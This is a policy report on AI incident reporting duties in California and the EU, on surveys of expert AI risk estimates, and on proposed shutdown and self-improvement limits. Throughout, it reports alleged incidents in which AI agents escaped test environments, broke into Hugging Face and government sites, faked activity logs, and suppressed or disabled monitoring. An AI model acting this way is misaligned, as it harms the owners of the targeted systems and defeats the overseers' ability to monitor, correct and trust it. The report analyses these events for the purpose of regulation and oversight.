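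On September 11, security researchers reported that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

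The timeline is hardest to establish for the Australian case, which concerns the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article does not give the date when OpenAI or the Australian government found out.

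| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When a government knew | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | July 9–13 | By July 21 | European Commission, shortly before July 21 | The victim, then OpenAI's voluntary statement |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By July 30 | European Commission, shortly before July 30 | Anthropic's voluntary statement |
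| Australian government websites | June (alleged) | Unclear | California by November 16; Australia unclear | Unclear; California's lawsuit describes it |
| DseWiki | May 11 to July 2 | Weeks before September 5 | European Commission by September 7 | Outside researchers and the press |
| RubyGems | May | Unclear | European Commission by September 18 | Outside researchers |
| Other losses of control at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | California by November 16 | State investigation and lawsuit |

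The public did not learn of any of these events, except possibly the Australian one, from a mandatory report. That is partly by design, since companies send incident reports to officials and the law shields much of their content from public disclosure. It is fairer to judge the reporting duties by whether officials learned anything sooner, or in more detail, than the public did.

### Whether reports reached California's emergency office

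California officials have not publicly identified any 2026 event as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The attack could have qualified only under the part of the definition that covers a model deceiving its developer.

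That part is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. About two weeks after Snow gave his answer, METR published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could still argue that this did not demonstrate a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

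A better candidate for a report emerged in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes this disclosure, which California cites in its lawsuit. If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the agents had used deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. It is not publicly known whether the company filed a report.

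There is also no public count of the reports OES has received, and the office's first annual summary is not due until January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The absence of public reports is therefore not evidence that nothing reportable happened.

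OES may know more than it can disclose. Large developers must send it confidential summaries of internal-use risk (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and those summaries might mention some of these events.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not released risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Outsiders could spot this possible violation because OpenAI's commitment was public, but they have no comparable way to spot a missing incident report.

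### Briefings and formal reports in Brussels

The European Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches through private briefings, reported by The Indian Express, before the public learned who was responsible. Such briefings give officials early notice, but they need not include what a formal report must, such as the root cause and the corrective action.

OpenAI also appears to have formally reported the Hugging Face attack. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on July 23 that the Commission had received a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Euractiv later wrote that the company had reported the incident to the AI Office. Public accounts of Anthropic's breaches mention only the briefing.

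News accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. Regnier said in early September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Reuters, took this to be a report about the wiki. But Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case, and it linked to its own story about what seems to have been the same statement. Regnier does not name the incident in the quoted remarks, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report. He also declined to say when the report arrived.

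The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, allows at most 15 days for a first report. If OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before reporting it in September, the report may well have been late, assuming the law required one.

The Commission was clearer about RubyGems. A spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had submitted no formal report. The lack of a report does not establish a violation, because the Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and OpenAI disputes that its agents did anything harmful. The Next Web similarly noted that nobody had shown measurable harm in the wiki case, so it was unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any.

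Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. If Küsters is right, OpenAI could lawfully have withheld even the clearest example of a formal European report.

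### The attorney general's lawsuit

California learned the most from an investigation that began after the attack was public. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, rather than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it tested its models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

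Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when he sued, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported no more than a third of them.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Some of the 80 incidents might be as serious as the one at Hugging Face, but others might involve an agent reaching the internet and doing nothing harmful. The state cannot say how serious they all were because, it alleges, OpenAI refused to give details of the full set. According to Bonta, the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

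OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. In the statements these outlets quoted, he neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80.

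Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But this makes the gap in public knowledge look larger, because the OpenAI figure emerged only because a state investigator asked for it, and there is no comparable figure for the other companies.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 5, when OpenAI confirmed the wiki case, it promised a framework for disclosing incidents. It published one on September 16. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found no information about such a framework at the company. OpenAI now says it will err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. In the same announcement, it disclosed further cases of misalignment, its term for models acting in ways their developers did not intend.

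This promise covers more than either law because it applies even without injury, damage or a risk of catastrophe. It is closer to the definition in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The wiki case would probably qualify under that definition, even if nobody was hurt.

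But OpenAI wrote the framework, decides which events fall under it, and could weaken it later. The company would take some legal risk if it ignored its promise, since Bonta is already suing it partly over earlier assurances about safety. That risk depends on someone outside the company discovering the omission.

An incident on September 20 gives an early indication of how the framework works. California alleges that an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI published its account by September 25, five days after the event, and Press Trust of India reported it that month. In the wiki case, OpenAI's confirmation had come two months after the activity ended. This is a large improvement, but only a single case. If the state's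 figures are right, more than 50 other incidents were still unpublished in mid-November.

### What the duties added

The public would probably have learned about most of these cases without any reporting duty. Hugging Face had its own reasons to announce a breach of its systems, and the researchers who found the wiki and RubyGems activity did not rely on official reports. Hugging Face's announcement also made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent once it knew its models were responsible.

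European officials got a little advance notice. Anthropic seems to have begun its review after OpenAI's announcement on July 21 and published the results on July 30, so it can hardly have told the Commission much more than a week before that. The Commission's power to demand further information was probably more useful than the early notice, since it had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. In California, SB 53's reporting duty produced no visible information about any of the known cases. The attorney general obtained the figure of 80 through his existing general powers of investigation.

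However, investigators need a reason to open an inquiry. Bonta opened his after Hugging Face had noticed the attack and spoken publicly. Mandatory reports are most useful when no victim does this, but both the Californian and European systems rely on the developer to notice the event and classify it correctly. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the wiki activity, according to The Next Web, so a stricter reporting deadline would not have helped until somebody told the company.

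The duties may also have encouraged disclosures that look voluntary. OpenAI notified the Commission less than two weeks before the AI Office gained the power to fine it, and a company that expects questions from a regulator has a reason to speak first. But OpenAI also faced a victim who was demanding answers. An OpenAI spokesperson, cited by KQED, said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack. It is unclear how much of this openness was due to the AI Act.

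These cases cannot show how often agents escape. Outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems cases on sites that anyone can inspect, and Hugging Face had staff who could recognise an attack. An agent that entered a small company's private network might go unnoticed. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent activity on public sites and against well-defended targets.

Only Anthropic has given anything like a rate, with three incidents in more than 140,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. This should not be compared with OpenAI's 80, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs that figure covers, and the two companies may count different things. Anthropic's figure also depends on how thoroughly the company reviewed its runs. A law could make such figures comparable by requiring every large developer to search its test records and publish how many runs it checked, how it checked them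 and what it counted as an incident.

Details of individual incidents would help with the scientific disagreement more than a total. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on leaky test environments. The September 20 escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its security, which suggests that containing these agents is harder than his explanation implies. He could reply that the environment was still badly built. Much better evidence would be a description of each of the 80 alleged incidents, including how well OpenAI had isolated the agents and what they did once they got out. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires OpenAI to publish these descriptions.

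## Whether expert estimates have moved closer

If new information were reducing disagreement among scientists, their answers to repeated survey questions should be getting closer. But few surveys question the same people again, and most recent ones closed before the incidents of summer 2026. These surveys can show that opinion has changed, but they seldom show why it changed.

### An attempt to settle the disagreement by discussion

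In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, tried to find out what would change experts' minds. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to identify the sources of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

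The 11 sceptics had taken part in a 2022 FRI forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because FRI chose both groups for their disagreement, their estimates do not show how common either view is.

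The participants read, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap.

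Discussion may not explain much of the movement either. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. One went from 21% to 18% mainly because the EU and the United States seemed somewhat likely to adopt regulation, so this estimate changed before any law had produced information.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about its consequences. Sceptics thought killing everyone would be difficult and that society would respond to early signs of danger. The groups' estimates for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30%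 for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants.

### The questions that might have narrowed the gap

The participants and FRI's staff proposed about 250 short-term questions whose answers might change people's estimates. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four. The table lists five of the questions, all of which resolve by 2030, and gives each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "no" figures from participants' other answers. Each figure is a separate median, so a group's "yes" and "no" figures need not average to its original estimate.

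| Question | Concerned: yes / no | Sceptics: yes / no | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group conclude that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test? | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% | Open; no known public finding covers all three abilities |
| Will at least three of five named safety researchers say their own estimate has halved? | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Open; looks less likely |
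| Will the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put AI extinction at 5% or more? | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% | Open; depends on a forecast in 2030 |
| Will a developer try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power? | 30% / 18% | 0.2% / 0.12% | Arguable |
| Will the US government require testing before AI systems are deployed? | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Open; federal testing is still voluntary |

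The METR question narrowed the gap between opponents the most. FRI expected its answer to reduce the gap for the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of that reduction would come from a "no", because several years without such a finding would slightly reassure the concerned group. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold but still leave the two groups' medians 24 points apart. The effects of different questions cannot be added together, because FRI did not ask how participants would respond to several answers at once.

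Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. For the concerned group, the most informative short-term question was whether at least three of five safety researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. Two of the five spoke publicly in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Nate Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he still thought human extinction was the most likely outcome. If neither halves his estimate by 2030, all three of the others would have to for the answer to be yes.

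The question about disabling a system shows how hard these events are to judge. OpenAI's staff intervened in a training run on September 20 after an agent escaped its test environment. Someone would have to decide whether the escape counts as seeking power and whether the intervention counts as disabling a system.

Progress in mathematics was not very informative. FRI asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, which the sceptics thought more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%). By September 2026, people were using AI to answer problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Even if that settles FRI's question, a "yes" would have put the concerned group's median at 20% instead of 24% and barely changed the sceptics' median.

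The result for required testing matters most for evidence-gathering mandates, because neither group's median would move. But participants spent no more than ten minutes on that question, which covered only whether the government would require tests. The METR question, which covered what tests might find, was forecast to reduce disagreement the most. On these forecasts, a testing mandate would reduce disagreement only slightly, and only through the test results.

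### Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They answered it before the EU's duties and SB 53, so this round cannot show how either law affected expert opinion.

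Respondents in every round estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation could be automated, the estimate was 2098. Changing the question moved the 2024 estimate by 56 years, far more than the 19-year shift between 2016 and 2024.

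The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts kept most of the questions the same but expanded the survey from two leading publication venues to six, so a different mix of researchers may explain part of the shift.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, also rose, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The average in 2024 was higher, at about 18%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

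The median estimate can rise without researchers agreeing more. If everyone doubled their estimate, the median would double and so would the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites 1,321 researchers' answers to this question, which ranged from 0% to 100% and probably came from the 2023 round. It also reports answers from 241 language models, with 90% of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, since they probably learned from much of the same text.

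Sampling makes the trend harder to interpret. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the 2023 rate at 15% and worried that researchers unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey. If more of those researchers ignored it in 2024, the median could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The survey probably also under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

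The researchers surveyed agreed more about some policies than about how dangerous AI is. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. But they were divided over the pace of AI development, with 34% most optimistic about a future with faster development, 34% preferring slower development and 29% preferring the current pace.

### A panel that answers more than once

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is better suited to measuring changes of mind because FRI can ask the same people a question again. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

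The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two surveys, taken nine months apart, that asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale rated electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 by the second survey, in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. This narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

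This is the clearest convergence measured in any of these surveys, but it concerns the size of AI's impact, not its danger. The averages also don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by more than one point.

Superforecasters also no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than the experts did. In 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The two groups also gave similar dates for human-level AI, 2047 and 2050 respectively. The two projects surveyed different experts, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on the repeated question.

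Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for one broad category of harm. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). People who disagree about extinction can therefore both expect such an event by 2050.

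The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Experts who disagree about how fast AI will progress can therefore appear to disagree about how dangerous it is. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming either rate of progress. These figures do not show that experts have become calmer, since both the people and the question changed.

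Test results might do more to bring estimates closer together on narrower risks. In a separate study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists how likely a human-caused epidemic would be in 2028 if AI models achieved certain test results in early 2026. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with that condition, and the best generalist forecasters answered similarly. But the test results were hypothetical, and people may respond differently to real ones.

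### Who changed their mind after the summer

Both of FRI's spring surveys closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Researchers were divided after the summer, but this one small survey doesn't show whether they were more or less divided than before.

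Individual experts mostly appear to have kept their positions. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% over the same period. Yann LeCun, who blamed the July attack on poor isolation, also kept his view.

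Another sceptic, Heidy Khlaaf, objected to how the worried side argues. Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could easily make a deadly virus, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. A fuller account of the July attack would not answer either objection. Xing's could be tested in a laboratory, while answering Khlaaf's would require the worried side to say what evidence would prove its claims wrong.

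Yoshua Bengio has described changing his mind about timelines. He said in a TED talk that "we" had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might take only a few years, because capabilities had visibly advanced faster than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's joint essay with the *AI 2027* authors doesn't show a similar change, because it recorded common ground on policy and appeared before the summer's incidents.

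There is some reason to think better evidence could narrow the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than moral values. Facts can in principle settle such disagreements, although people who interpret the same evidence differently may still disagree.

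In the statements these outlets quoted, however, no expert attributed a change of view to information that a law had required a company to disclose. The nearest case is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which reportedly led some readers to expect faster progress, but Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily. Mandates have also had little chance to change scientists' views so far, because officials keep the incident reports confidential. FRI surveys its panel every month, so it could ask the same experts for their estimates before and after mandated disclosures, and ask those whose estimates changed why.

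## From disclosure to proposed limits in California and beyond

California started moving from disclosure towards limits in 2026, while scientists were still divided and before the state had published any figures from SB 53's incident reports. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. In August, OpenAI called for a stronger version. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, and on November 18 his administration released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. By December 2, legislators had drafted bills but enacted none.

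### What the November report proposes

The September order created no limits of its own. It asked experts to consider a shutoff requirement, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* lists the order's other subjects: outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and incident reports that cover loss of control. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had included outside audits and a kill switch.

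The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from the Office of Emergency Services (OES) and four outside experts. It recommends changing almost every part of SB 53.

| | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | The state sets a baseline |
| Outside testing | The company discloses whether it used any | Compulsory, by licensed verifiers who give the state unredacted findings |
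| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, and for more kinds of incident |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | Officials may order one, and courts may review it |
| AI that develops AI | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Companies disclose the computing power involved, and the state may cap it |
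| Whistleblowers | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees as well |

If a company's AI agents broke into a hospital network, the company would have the first duty to contain them. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, it would follow a protocol prepared with its cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. The state could step in if the company could not or would not act, but officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model.

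According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, the order would take effect immediately, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

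This would give California a default rule for emergencies, under which a model would stay off during a dispute unless a judge intervened. The report concedes that officials would struggle to stop a model already running on independent servers elsewhere. The power would therefore do little about published weights. Independent testers would at least check beforehand whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other machines.

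The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI) comes closest to a limit on capability. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes RSI as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. A cap with that wording might not cover the speed-up METR studied at Anthropic, because human researchers still took part.

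Computing power is a more practical basis for a cap because it is easier to measure than a speed-up in research, which Anthropic had to redefine twice in five months. Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and officials could base a limit on those figures if that use posed a catastrophic risk.

Accounts differ on who would have to comply. Newsom's office says the baseline standards would bind "all AI companies", while Anadolu mentions only major developers of advanced models. Continuous outside testing would be a heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI. According to CalMatters, the report also suggests a surcharge on verifiers' fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

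### What legislators have done since

The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. On November 23, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If that failed, he expected the next administration to finish the work "five, six months later" (KALW, 2026, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*). The timetable was tight because newly elected legislators take office on December 7, about halfway through the 30 days.

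By December 1, Newsom was planning an executive order as a fallback. He told an audience in San Francisco that he would issue it the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws that had not yet been passed. He also said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. CalMatters could not confirm which four he meant, but its article *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, which would fill the main gap in his own SB 813.

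Most of the decisions will fall to Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January. In September neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to the requirements Newsom was calling for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Becerra promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His list does not include a cap on RSI, the most restrictive of the proposals, so support for the cap may be the least secure.

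### What caused the change

The mandated reports are the least likely cause. The first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, more than three months after Newsom's order. His office justified the new proposals by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests, and the best-known of these became public without a mandated report. OES advised on the report and may have drawn on confidential filings, but nobody outside the government can check whether it did.

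Publicity about the incidents clearly mattered, but it did not lead directly to limits. On August 10, almost three weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme to help state and local agencies detect and respond to cyberattacks. The programme protected possible victims but imposed no requirements on developers.

More than five weeks passed before Newsom's order. In that time, METR and Redwood published their investigation, outsiders exposed the wiki and RubyGems activity, and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him, and then Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. CalMatters attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. The insiders probably added to that alarm by telling people how to interpret the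 break-ins, which LeCun and others had treated as ordinary security failures. But the warnings and incidents came within a few weeks of each other, so no one can separate their effects.

Newsom is widely expected to run for president in 2028, and he presented the report in Washington as a contrast with President Trump. Electoral politics may therefore explain the publicity and the hurry. It explains the substance less well, because if limits on AI had been an easy way to win votes in California, at least one candidate for governor would presumably have promised them in September.

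Industry opposition had also softened. Several of the largest developers fought SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 OpenAI called for more than SB 53 required. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October that courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, won a seat in Congress in November, helped by more than $3 million from Public First Action. Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reports that the group supports AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic.

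Companies may find it easier to support stronger rules in general than a particular bill. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large developers "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. When Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

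The published record suggests that SB 53 produced institutions and a text to amend, but much less evidence about AI. It gave the state an office that receives incident reports, and it gave verifiers published frameworks to check. Several of the new recommendations change its terms, such as the 15-day deadline. State officials also decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify for a report, which revealed a fault in the law's design. Legislators discussed this fault on October 27 at a hearing on SB 53's outcomes, where Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills.

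The RSI proposal may be an exception to the pattern, but SB 53 can't be credited for it. The proposal is not among the subjects CalMatters listed from the September order. METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic at the start of November, and Wiener called the finding "very worrying" within a day or so. The study may have influenced the report published two weeks later, but its evidence came from access that a company had granted voluntarily.

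### The same incidents in Washington

Federal officials knew about the same incidents but responded differently. Trump described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy" and concern about catastrophic risk as a "hoax". In September he and the heads of several leading companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is voluntary and which companies can ignore without breaking the law. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum standard that states can exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

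Members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules than the president wants, and some go further than California's report:

- Ted Lieu, a new member of the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers over frontier AI before the current session ends, according to Saxena's outlet, Broadband Breakfast.
- Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, as Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports.
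- Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently.

Under Khanna's plan, the ban would continue until Congress agreed on safeguards. SB 53 has no such default rule. A sceptic would object that a temporary ban would become permanent if the two sides never agreed.

Amodei published his own outline for a law on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejects a full pause, and some safety experts told Common Dreams that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

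In Brussels, the AI Office used its existing powers to request information after the incidents. Three governments thus responded differently to the same attack on Hugging Face, one with a voluntary accord, one with proposed limits and one with an inquiry. Their choices depended at least as much on who was in office and what the law already allowed as on the evidence.

### How far AI advanced in the meantime

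Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scores OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. That 17-point gain took 13 months, while a gain of about the same size, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, took 21.

Those 13 months closely match the legislative calendar. GPT-5 came out seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, and Astra came out two weeks before he ordered a review of it. California took that long to bring one disclosure law into force and discover a gap in it.

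At the same rate of about 16 points a year, the leading score would rise 7 or 8 points in the five or six months Newsom expected to lose by waiting for Becerra. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028, when the leading score would be about 20 points above Astra's. A special session could shorten the delay considerably, since CalMatters reports that laws passed in one could take effect immediately.

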